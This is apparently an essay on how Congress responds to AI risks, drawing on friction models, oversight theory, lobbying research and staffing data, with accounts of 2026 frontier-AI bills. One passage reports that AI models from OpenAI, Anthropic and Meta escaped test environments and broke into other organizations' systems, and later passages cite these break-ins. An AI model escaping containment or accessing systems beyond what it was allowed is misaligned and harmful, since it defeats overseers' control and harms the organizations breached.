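Policy hardly moves for long periods and then changes rapidly in short bursts, a pattern Jones and Baumgartner call punctuated equilibrium. Ideally, legislators would watch many indicators of a problem, weight each by its reliability and relevance, and adjust policy whenever the total moved. Jones and Baumgartner show that policy changes would then follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which moderate changes are fairly common and huge ones almost never happen. In practice, bursts occur because the weights can change overnight. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant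 until photographs of the abuse came out.

### The cost of acting

Even when an issue has legislators' attention, agreeing on what to do takes a lot of effort. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) begins with the example of Social Security, the federal pension program. Between 1939 and 1950 Congress made only two very minor changes to it, although two presidents urged reform, members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone, and committees in both chambers held hearings and approved legislation. Then, in 1950, Congress raised benefits by 77% in one law.

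Jones and colleagues call the costs behind such delays institutional friction, and their simplest model of it is

R = bS − C

where R is the institution's response, S is the strength of the incoming signal, b is the benefit the institution draws from the signal, and C is the cost of acting. The response is zero until bS exceeds C. The numbers below are invented, with b = 0.8 and C = 4.

| Signal (S) | Benefit (bS) | Response (R) |
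|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 5.6 |

The signal can rise from 2 to 5 without the institution responding. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the institution had suddenly discovered the problem.

C includes several kinds of cost. In Congress the largest is usually the cost of reaching agreement, since a law needs both chambers and normally the president. Members also have to gather the information they need. Before that, someone has to notice that there is a decision to make, which Jones and colleagues count as a cognitive cost.

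This formula explains silence and sudden action, but it cannot explain overreaction. Friction only makes the response smaller. Without it, a signal of 12 would have produced a response of 9.6. A larger burst requires the ignored signals to pile up. Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds. If the three earlier signals had accumulated, Congress would face a total of 23 and respond with 14.4, well above what the latest signal would justify on its own.

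### Fifty years of bursts

Nobody can measure every signal that reaches Congress, so Jones and colleagues looked at the results: hearings, laws, executive orders and New York Times stories since the 1940s. They sorted these into 19 policy topics and calculated how much each topic's share changed from one year to the next. A rise in health from 10% to 12% of hearings, for example, counted as a 20% increase. They did much the same for categories of the federal budget, using spending adjusted for inflation.

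They then calculated the kurtosis of each set of changes, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. The calculation raises each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, so one enormous jump counts for more than many moderate ones. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A much higher figure usually means many tiny changes, a few huge ones and few in between.

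The table lists the institutions from lowest to highest cost, as Jones and colleagues ranked them. The last column gives a second measure, the slope of a curve fitted to the increases. A slope closer to zero means that very large increases are relatively common.

| What they counted | Kurtosis | Slope for increases |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times stories | 10.2 | 0.885 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.647 |
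| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.575 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.507 |
| Statutes | 23.8 | 0.448 |
| Budget authority (permission to spend) | 85.3 | not comparable |

These kurtosis values are all above 3, and the broad pattern fits the theory. They average about 72 for budgets, 23 for policymaking in general, and 6 for news coverage, elections and the stock market, where nobody has to negotiate an agreement.

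Two of the results do not fit. A committee chair can schedule a hearing much more easily than Congress can pass a law, yet hearings have a higher kurtosis than statutes. Executive orders have a kurtosis of about 10, no higher than newspaper coverage. Perhaps Jones and colleagues overestimated how hard it is to issue an executive order, since a president has to settle disputes among agencies but doesn't need anyone else's vote. That would fit the recent history of AI policy, in which Trump signed orders on data centers and on state laws while Congress was still arguing.

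Both misfits disappear in the slope column, where statutes have the most extreme increases, followed by executive orders and then hearings. Jones and colleagues consider slope the more accurate measure because a handful of extreme values can distort kurtosis. They had already left out changes of more than 1,000% for that reason. But they calculated slopes from changes in the number of laws or hearings on a topic, and kurtosis from changes in the topic's share of the total, so the two columns may differ partly because of the method.

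The counts also give every law equal weight. Ten minor health laws in one year would register as a burst, while a single law that transformed the health system would barely show. The budget figures don't have this problem because they measure money.

Increases were more abrupt than decreases. Jones and colleagues describe a "rush" when government takes on a new responsibility and more caution when it gives one up. Regulating frontier models would be a new responsibility, so if Congress acts, its first law could be large.

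### Copying and media storms

Besides friction, bursts may also happen because politicians take cues from one another. When they can't judge a problem for themselves, they may assume that a colleague who starts talking about it knows something. Each new speaker then gives the others another reason to join in, a process political scientists call a cascade. Cascades can also prolong silence, since politicians who see nobody else worrying may conclude that nothing is wrong.

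Walgrave and Vliegenthart tried to separate the two causes in Belgium, using weekly questions in parliament and daily coverage in nine news outlets from 1993 to 2000. To estimate friction, they predicted each party's attention to an issue from its own past behavior, including the time since its last big jump. To estimate copying, they predicted it from what other parties had been doing. They then removed each part and checked how much burstiness was left, using L-kurtosis, which runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.125 for a normal distribution.

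| | Parliament | News media |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| After removing friction | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| After removing copying | 0.636 | 0.559 |
| After removing both | 0.446 | 0.443 |

Friction explained more than copying in both places. In parliament, copying explained almost nothing beyond what friction did, which is surprising because members can ask questions with little help from anyone. Opposition parties copied slightly more than governing ones. Even with both causes removed, the remaining changes were far from normally distributed, so something else was also producing bursts.

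The method can mistake a shared reaction for copying. If one party asks about a train crash this week and another asks about it the next, the second may have read about the crash in the newspaper rather than copied the first.

News coverage can also set off bursts of attention in Congress. In *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) compared New York Times front pages with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006. They defined a media storm as coverage of a subject that jumps by at least 150% in a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page, and stays high for at least a week. They found 61 storms on domestic subjects.

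Without a storm, each extra percentage point of front-page coverage was associated with an extra 0.26 points in a topic's share of hearings. The increase was 0.39 points with a storm in one of the previous three months and 0.53 points with storms in two of them. The share of Americans who called a topic the country's most important problem made no clear difference.

In the same model, however, each storm month also lowers the starting point by 2.4 percentage points, so a storm predicts more hearings than equally heavy coverage without one only when a topic averages more than about 18% of the front page over three months. The study also leaves out defense, trade and foreign affairs, which cover much of what members discuss about AI and China.

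Walgrave and colleagues illustrate the effect by contrasting the collapse of the energy company Enron, which affected the national economy, with the court battle over removing Terri Schiavo's feeding tube, which affected one family. Congress held hearings on both. They think Congress would have held some on Enron without a media storm, but probably none on Schiavo. They did not test this, but if they are right, a storm can bring a question to Congress almost regardless of how many people the question affects.

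### The surge of 2026

The broadest bill of 2026 on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was ready before the September surge. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it in July. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had defended the moratorium on state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explains that the bill would make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and it lost the support of some Democrats and safety advocates as a result.

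That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings immediately. They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify about the dangers (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026)). Their party was in the minority, so they could not schedule the hearings themselves.

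In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that within a week, lawmakers began new bipartisan efforts and revived older bills. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on S. 2938, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. In their letter, they cited the recent break-ins and argued that industry-run tests were "not enough". Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to be sure it continued.

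On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass an AI bill by unanimous consent, the quickest route. The bill would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their most advanced AI systems. Kennedy had said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. The Senate had passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in 2025, but this time Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He argued that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

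Passing a bill by unanimous consent is very easy until one senator objects, and then it becomes very hard. Paul's objection also kept the Senate from deciding a large question with hardly any scrutiny. Kennedy wanted companies to control the switch, while a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senators had good reason to debate which was safer, and granting Kennedy's request would have skipped that debate.

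Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. These were among the most prominent on the risks of advanced AI:

| Bill | Main proposal | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Published safety frameworks; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Sponsors released a revised outline by late November |
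| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department program to test advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Kennedy's bill | Kill switch controlled by companies | Paul blocked it on September 16 |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Kill switch, with federal power to order shutdowns | Lieu was seeking support in September |
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Expected to build on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | Text still unpublished in mid-September |

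Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to go further and ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Committees had approved 11 other AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The article also lists the Great American AI Act among the subjects under discussion, but that proposal had not become law by late November.

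The House did pass a related bill that week. It would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, the Associated Press reported. Its subject was narrower than the control of frontier models, but electricity bills affect millions of households.

The friction model describes this episode reasonably well. Suppose the warnings were a signal of 12, with b still at 0.8. If the friction is 1 for a public letter, 4 for a hearing and 10 for a new law, the responses are 8.6, 5.6 and zero. One event can therefore produce many letters and statements, some hearings and no law. The election added to the friction, because the House had only days left before its recess. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.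 The Senate Republican whip, John Barrasso, said he did not expect a vote and mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities.

But the model can make disagreement look like delay. Johnson thought the industry's warnings were overstated and that government restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. They opposed the policy and did not need more time to reach agreement. Counting their opposition as part of C is mathematically convenient, but it hides that Johnson had considered the proposals and thought them unwise.

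Attention also rose unevenly. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, in the middle of the surge. Democrats and a few Republicans were doing most of the talking about AI. Some of them may have been copying each other, but they had all heard the same warnings.

The November midterms changed the politics of AI without any new incident. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democratic gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not to an end of the patchwork of state laws. Leaders who want a vote can make one easier to get, but the president opposes new restrictions and could veto them.

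By November 27 there was still no law on frontier AI. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) relayed a New York Times report that committees were fighting over which should lead, a dispute that has encouraged proposals for a separate AI committee. The revised FRONTIER Act would put a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Trahan had argued in September that placing it there would keep AI safety "out in the open" rather than inside the national security agencies.

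### Why small questions would win

Friction can explain a long silence followed by many bills, but it doesn't by itself favor small questions. The formula has no term for size, and if a larger danger produces a stronger signal, Congress should respond to it sooner.

A small question can get a response when a larger one doesn't if it is much easier to settle. Suppose a bill on frontier models has a signal of 12 and a cost of 10, while a narrower bill has a signal of 6 and a cost of 2. With b at 0.8, the frontier bill gets no response and the narrower one gets 2.8. The Take It Down Act was easier to settle because members agreed on it, but they sometimes agree on very large questions too. Solender points out that after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, bipartisan majorities passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending and a $280 billion bill on semiconductors and research.

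Signals can also be out of proportion to the stakes. One family's court case can fill the front pages, while a clause that overrides dozens of state laws may go unnoticed for weeks. The friction model takes signal strength as given, so it cannot explain why one danger produces a stronger signal than another.

The model is also too easy to fit to a single episode after the fact. If a bill fails, one can always say that the obstacles were too great, and if it passes, that the signal was strong enough. Jones and colleagues avoided this by ranking institutions by how hard it was for them to act before looking at the results. A similar test for AI would rank the bills before Congress voted, perhaps by how many committees and party leaders had to agree to each, and then check whether the easier ones moved first.

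## Why do some AI harms reach a committee room and others not?

Congress often learns of a harm because somebody complains, so which harms reach a committee depends partly on who can complain and what members gain by listening.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

By the early 1980s many scholars believed that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued in reply that Congress was supervising them in a way that took less effort. Magazinnik's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, break this argument into its premises.

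McCubbins and Schwartz assume that Congress can monitor agencies in two ways. In police-patrol oversight, members look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, members give citizens and interest groups the means to find problems, such as access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, and then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz also assume that members seek credit and avoid blame because they want to win reelection, and that agencies are agents of Congress, doing work it has delegated to them.

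On these premises, members should prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol can use up a committee's time on decisions that bother nobody. A complaint takes a member almost no effort, because the person complaining has already done the monitoring, and it identifies a voter or group that will be grateful for help. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress would keep up its oversight, and that agencies were highly accountable as a result.

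A 1946 act gave congressional committees a duty of "continuous watchfulness" over federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight* (2010). But House oversight hearings, excluding those of the appropriations committees, fell from 782 in the first half of 1983 to 287 in the first half of 1997, according to a count by the political scientist Joel Aberbach in Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out*. That drop does not prove neglect, since a member can answer a complaint with a letter or phone call. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than earlier researchers had thought.

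Policy disagreements, as well as complaints, may trigger hearings. McGrath (2012) studied hearings from 1947 to 2006 and found that committees held oversight hearings mainly when they disagreed with an agency's policies and needed few resources to hold them.

The premise about agents fits AI badly, because a company that builds a chatbot is not doing work that Congress delegated to it, and Congress does not set its budget. Members can question its chief executive in public, but they usually need a new law to change what the company must do. They can therefore hear a complaint about an AI company as easily as one about an agency, but acting on it can be far harder.

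### What an alarm requires

A complaint works only if someone knows about the harm and can name its cause while there is still time to help. Bawn adds in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that such alarms come by definition from groups that a decision affects, and that Congress can make it easier for the groups it favors to raise them.

Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, met all of these conditions. In 2023 a classmate used AI to turn an ordinary photograph of her into a fake nude and shared it on Snapchat. She knew what had happened and which platform was showing the picture. Her mother reached Senator Cruz, who has said that the company left the images up for months until his office intervened. Cruz could help her family with a phone call and then introduce the Take It Down Act to help others. Many victims are worse placed because they do not know that images of them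 are circulating or who made them.

People who lose a benefit because of a hidden algorithm may know they were harmed without knowing why. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Colin Lecher's 2018 report for The Verge describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. She noticed at once, but the nurse who assessed her could not explain the cut. It took a lawsuit by legal aid lawyers to reveal that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced errors for hundreds of people.

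Without those lawyers, each person might have blamed a nurse or a missing form. A legislator's staff would then have received what looked like unrelated personal problems and might have solved several without seeing the pattern. The risk is greater in the states, which run many benefit programs. Seifter (2018) finds that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely.

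Complaints also reveal only some of an algorithm's mistakes. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. An agency could stop these complaints by approving everybody, and legislators who relied on complaints alone would think the algorithm had improved.

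A low-probability catastrophe has no victims until it happens, and then it may be too late to help them. Congress can be slow to hold hearings on this kind of danger, as the coronavirus pandemic showed. In *Hearings on the Hill*, a book about congressional witnesses, Ban, Park and You found only two hearings that mentioned the word "coronavirus" in 2019, then five in January 2020, 39 in February, and more than 50 in the first two weeks of March. On March 3 the chair of the Senate health committee still believed that "most people in the United States are at low risk". Members could not have held hearings in 2019 on a virus that nobody had identified. They could have examined the country's preparations for a pandemic, but a search for "coronavirus" would miss any hearing that did.

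Smaller accidents can serve as evidence of a danger that has no identifiable victims. Members could point to the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 as signs of a larger danger because people could see and trace the harm. But nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe the way a senator's staff can check whether a picture is still online. Cameron and Gordon argue that an election challenger's warnings about an incumbent can inform voters well if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise, opponents can dismiss them as "fake" or "phony". Warnings to legislators are similarly easy to dismiss when they are hard to verify.

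People who raise alarms too often may also lose their audience. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeals courts in which a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. Advocates who warn of catastrophe face this problem even when they are right. If ten new models each carry a 1% chance of disaster, someone who warns about all ten has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster.

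### Credit, blame and votes

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew treated members of Congress as if they cared only about reelection and asked how they would behave. He expected them to advertise themselves, claim credit and take positions. To claim credit, a member has to persuade voters that he or she personally made something good happen, which is easiest when the benefit is small and specific. Taking a position only requires saying something that voters like, even if no action follows.

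This would help explain why members hold hearings on large AI questions but pass laws on narrower ones. A member can gain from warning about superhuman AI at a hearing, even without a bill. To get credit for a result, though, a member does better with one that constituents can see, such as the removal of a fake image.

R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can trace an outcome to their representative only if they notice an effect, connect it to something the government did, and see what their own member contributed. The Take It Down Act makes each step easy, because a picture disappears, a law with a memorable name requires its removal, and the member's vote is on record. Voters have no effect to notice when a catastrophe never happens. Oversight of agencies is also hard to trace, because voters may credit the agency for an improvement that their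 representative demanded.

This matters even when voters don't watch Congress closely. Arnold pointed out that challengers search incumbents' voting records for anything they can use, so members try to anticipate what voters would object to if a rival told them. This pressure is strongest when votes are recorded, and weaker when party leaders put a question inside a large bill or when an agency decides it.

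Electoral incentives may explain less than these theories suggest. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm*, cite a rare test in which constituents' interests had little effect on how much oversight members did. Some members also work on a subject because they think it is important, a motive Mayhew deliberately left out of his assumption.

### Identifiable victims

A named victim may move people more than statistics about millions. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who had earned $5 could give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people. When they read both, they gave $1.43.

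Later research found much less of an effect. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help, which means identification explained about 0.25% of the variation. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no clear effect.

These experiments mostly measured small gifts by members of the public, and legislators may react differently. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone as citizens to some common errors, such as sticking with a failing choice because they had already invested in it. Experience therefore may not protect legislators from bias, but the study did not test their reactions to victims.

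Committees have reasons to favor harms that already have victims, even if members feel no more sympathy for one person than for a statistic. Ban and colleagues report that at a Senate hearing on children's online safety in February 2023, Senator Dick Durbin introduced two witnesses as people the problem had "personally impacted" and said that they spoke for many others. Such testimony makes a harm easier to picture, gives reporters someone to interview, and makes a vote against a bill harder to explain to constituents.

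### Lobbyists as extra staff

Once an alarm has sounded, a member still needs time and knowledge to act on it. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly supply these to legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff doubt that lobbying is mainly vote buying, partly because the apparent prices are so low. By one estimate, farm groups won votes on a 1985 bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

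Their theory assumes that influence takes work, that legislators are short of time and care about several subjects, some more than others, and that lobbyists can specialize. Suppose a member's office has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them on AI. If a lobbyist does ten hours of the office's work for free and the office divides the freed time in the same proportions, only two of those hours go to AI. An office that already spends 60 hours on AI would spend six more. Lobbyists therefore get the most from their strongest allies.

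A lobbyist's help usually works more like a matching grant, because the office has to do part of the work. The lobbyist may suggest an amendment, for example, but the member's staff must develop it and find supporters. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends on AI, the original 20 hours produce 40 hours of work. Since each hour now produces more, the office may decide to spend 30 hours of its own, which leaves 70 for everything else. Lobbyists can change what a member works on this way even if the member's views stay the same.

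The theory also predicts that groups without campaign money or large memberships can get access if they offer useful research. Hall and Miler tested this idea on a 1997 fight over federal air pollution standards, using lobbyists' records and interviews. Both industry and public interest groups helped their allies in Congress, and the help made those members more likely to challenge or defend the standards. Industry's help had more effect, though its campaign contributions did not explain the advantage. The study covered only one case, which concerned a specific rule already under debate.

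AI companies have greatly increased their lobbying. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. These figures do not measure how hard the industry lobbies against regulation, because Anthropic has supported some safety rules that other companies oppose.

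Safety advocates have provided staff as well as arguments. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic AI risks. The fellows worked for their host offices and were not lobbyists, but they eased the same shortage of time that Hall and Deardorff describe.

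Both sides have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Hall and Deardorff's theory does not cover this spending, which aims to change who sits in Congress.

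People who have lost benefits to an algorithm have no comparable sponsor. Legal aid lawyers or a disability group may support them, but both have many other cases.

### Who gets to testify

Committee chairs have the final say on most witnesses, though since 1970 the rules have let the minority party call its own on at least one day of a hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, sorts 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 hearings held between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types. The table shows some of these types.

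| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agency officials | 25.0% |
| Businesses, trade associations and farm groups | 17.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Citizens without an organization | 2.8% |

AI hearings seem to rely more on business witnesses than hearings in general do. By Stanford's count, 37% of AI witnesses in 2025 came from industry, more than twice the long-run share for all subjects, although the two counts define their groups differently.

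Ban and colleagues then estimated how much "analytical information" (testable claims about a policy) witnesses gave, using the share of certain keywords in their House testimony. Officials and researchers scored highest, while unaffiliated citizens and religious groups scored lowest. The gap was modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use 32 more of these keywords than a citizen. Keywords are also a rough measure, since they can miss checkable facts such as Dobbs's loss of 24 hours of care a week.

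Committees chose witnesses to suit their purpose. At hearings without a bill, they invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporations. When they had a bill, they invited relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. A harm without an organized group behind it is therefore at a disadvantage when members have a bill to amend.

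Party control also affected who testified. When the president's party did not control the House, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points. Committees controlled by the president's party may hear more from the people who run a program and less from outsiders who could dispute their account. The Senate hearing on the AI Action Plan, at which Kratsios was the only witness, fits that pattern, though one hearing is weak evidence.

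### When it makes sense to wait

Legislators who wait for complaints may be making good use of their time. They cannot inspect every AI system, but they can learn from complaints which ones are hurting people. Acting on complaints can also work. Feinstein found in *Congress in the Administrative State* that agency misconduct was 18.5% less likely to recur if Congress had held a hearing on it, although committees may choose cases that agencies are readier to fix.

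Whether waiting is enough depends on how much harm the complaints leave behind. Let H be the expected harm, q the chance that someone raises an alarm once the harm has begun, and r the share of the harm that a response can still prevent or repair. Alarms then leave H × (1 − qr). If a patrol would catch a share d of that remaining harm in advance, and costs c, it is worth doing when

d × H × (1 − qr) > c

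The values below are invented, with H = 100, d = 0.1 and c = 6 in every case.

| | q | r | Harm left by alarms | Gain from a patrol | Worth the cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 46 | 4.6 | No |
| Hidden benefits algorithm | 0.2 | 0.8 | 84 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 10 | Yes |

The result for catastrophe depends on H, the number people disagree about most. If the danger is a thousand times less likely than the table assumes, the gain from a patrol falls from 10 to 0.01, and a committee would do better to spend its time elsewhere. A legislator who thinks the risk is that small can reasonably decline to look for it.

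Organized groups can also raise an alarm before anyone is hurt. AI safety groups have done this for years, and in 2026 employees of AI companies joined them. Members of Congress responded by introducing bills and demanding hearings, so future harms can reach Congress without a victim. An early alarm also leaves time to act, which raises r above zero. If r rose to 0.4, 80 units of harm would remain instead of 100.

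But early warnings depend on people who have access to the evidence and are willing to publish it. The companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. Warnings also depend on sympathetic legislators, because lobbying, as Hall and Deardorff describe it, gives allies more time and does little to persuade opponents.

The case for waiting is weakest when a hidden algorithm causes the harm. A legislator does not need to believe a forecast to take that harm seriously, because people are already losing care or money. These people may complain about their own cases for years without anyone discovering that the same software made all the decisions.

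## Do committees have the staff, time and expertise to examine AI?

If nobody complains about a hidden benefits algorithm, a committee will find it only if someone on its staff has time to look. Committee capacity means the staff, time, expertise and legal powers a committee can apply to a question. Even an ordinary hearing uses a lot of it. MacDonald's *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy* cites a committee staff director's estimate that one hour of hearings takes about 100 hours of staff work to prepare. At that rate, the House's two-and-a-half-hour hearing on AI regulation in May 2025 would have taken one person more than six weeks to prepare.

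### How many staff has Congress lost?

Published figures for the decline differ. The R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* put committee staff at 33% below 1994 and the staff of Congress's support agencies at 39% below. These agencies, which include GAO, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), serve both parties. Noveck told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staff were roughly 40% smaller than in 1980 and that the support agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s (*The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*).

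Both committee figures are roughly right, but R Street's covers both chambers and Noveck's covers only the House. R Street's matches a table of full-time employees by Brookings (2017), a Washington research institute, although the table's nearest baseline is 1993. Noveck's comes from a CRS count, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) provides a similar count for the Senate. Together the two chambers had 28% fewer committee staff in 2022 than in 1980.

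The 45% figure for support agencies is harder to justify. Noveck's source is a 2017 blog post, *Legislative Branch Support Staffing Down 45 Percent Since 1975*, which quotes a Brookings writer. But according to the yearly counts in Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies* (2017), total staff fell 35% between 1975 and 2015. Even from the period's peak in 1978, the drop was 42%.

| Published figure | Staff covered | Underlying counts | Actual change |
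|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, 33% below 1994 | House and Senate | 3,141 (1993) to 2,115 (2015) | −33% |
| Committees, about 40% below 1980 | House only | 1,991 (1980) to 1,170 (2023) | −41% |
| Support agencies, 39% below 1994 | All support agencies | 6,166 (1993) to 3,833 (2015) | −38% |
| Support agencies, 45% below the mid-1970s | All support agencies | 5,893 (1975) to 3,833 (2015) | −35% |

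The third row also depends on the baseline year. GAO had already lost almost 400 people by 1994, and the agencies' loss measured from that year was only 34%. The CRS counts of committee staff come from telephone directories, which can miss people or list them twice, so small changes in the counts mean little.

Most of the committee staff losses came in the House in a single year. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. The House has not reversed that cut. Senate committee staff also shrank that year, but by 2022 it had reached 1,194, 9% more than in 1994. The support agencies have regained a little of the staff they lost. The Congressional Budget Office grew from 235 employees in 2015 to about 270 in 2025, by its own count, and the Government Accountability Office grew from 2,989 in 2015 to roughly 3,170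 in 2020.

The House had slightly more staff in 2023 than in 1977, but its committees lost 38% of theirs. Over the same period, staff roughly tripled in leaders' offices and more than quadrupled in administrative offices. The House could have kept more of its staff in committees. Its decision to put them elsewhere fits Curry's account, in which leaders gain power when other members know less.

Members' own offices can't easily make up for what committees lack. An average House office has 15 staff, about seven of them in the member's district, and also has to answer constituents. Noveck reports that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, or about 150,000 for each member.

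### Fewer witnesses, and fewer officials

Committees also hear from far fewer people than they once did. John Rackey, Lauren Bell and Kevin Kosar recorded every identifiable witness before the House's standing committees from 1971 to 2016, counting 435,293 people at 42,509 hearings. They reported in Good Authority, a political science publication, that the number of witnesses peaked at 32,898 in the Congress of 1977–78 and had fallen to 6,632 by 2015–16. The average per hearing fell from 17.1 to 4.2.

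Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 1,900 hearings in the first of those Congresses and 1,600 in the second. The number of hearings fell by less than a fifth, and most of the decline in total witnesses came from having fewer at each hearing.

Rackey, Bell and Kosar attribute the decline to members using hearings to get media attention and to House leaders taking over much of the committees' power to write laws, rather than to staff cuts. Some witnesses also stay away. "Nobody wants to testify anymore," a former House subcommittee policy director told them, explaining that cabinet secretaries and their deputies turned down invitations.

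A short witness list is sometimes better, because members can press each of four witnesses for longer, while 17 may repeat each other. But it leaves less room for someone who disagrees with the rest.

MacDonald collected records of more than 2,700 hearings that the House Energy and Commerce Committee held between 1969 and 2018 without a bill under consideration. Researchers often count such hearings as oversight of federal agencies, but MacDonald read the chair's opening statement at 365 of them and found that 45% involved no scrutiny of an agency. In 2015 and 2016, for example, one subcommittee held nine hearings in a "Disrupter Series" about new technology and markets.

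He could not read every transcript this closely, so he used the number of executive branch witnesses as a substitute measure. He tested it on the 143 hearings of 1987–88, all of which he had read. The estimated probability that a hearing was mainly about an agency's decisions was 43% with three such witnesses and 62% with six.

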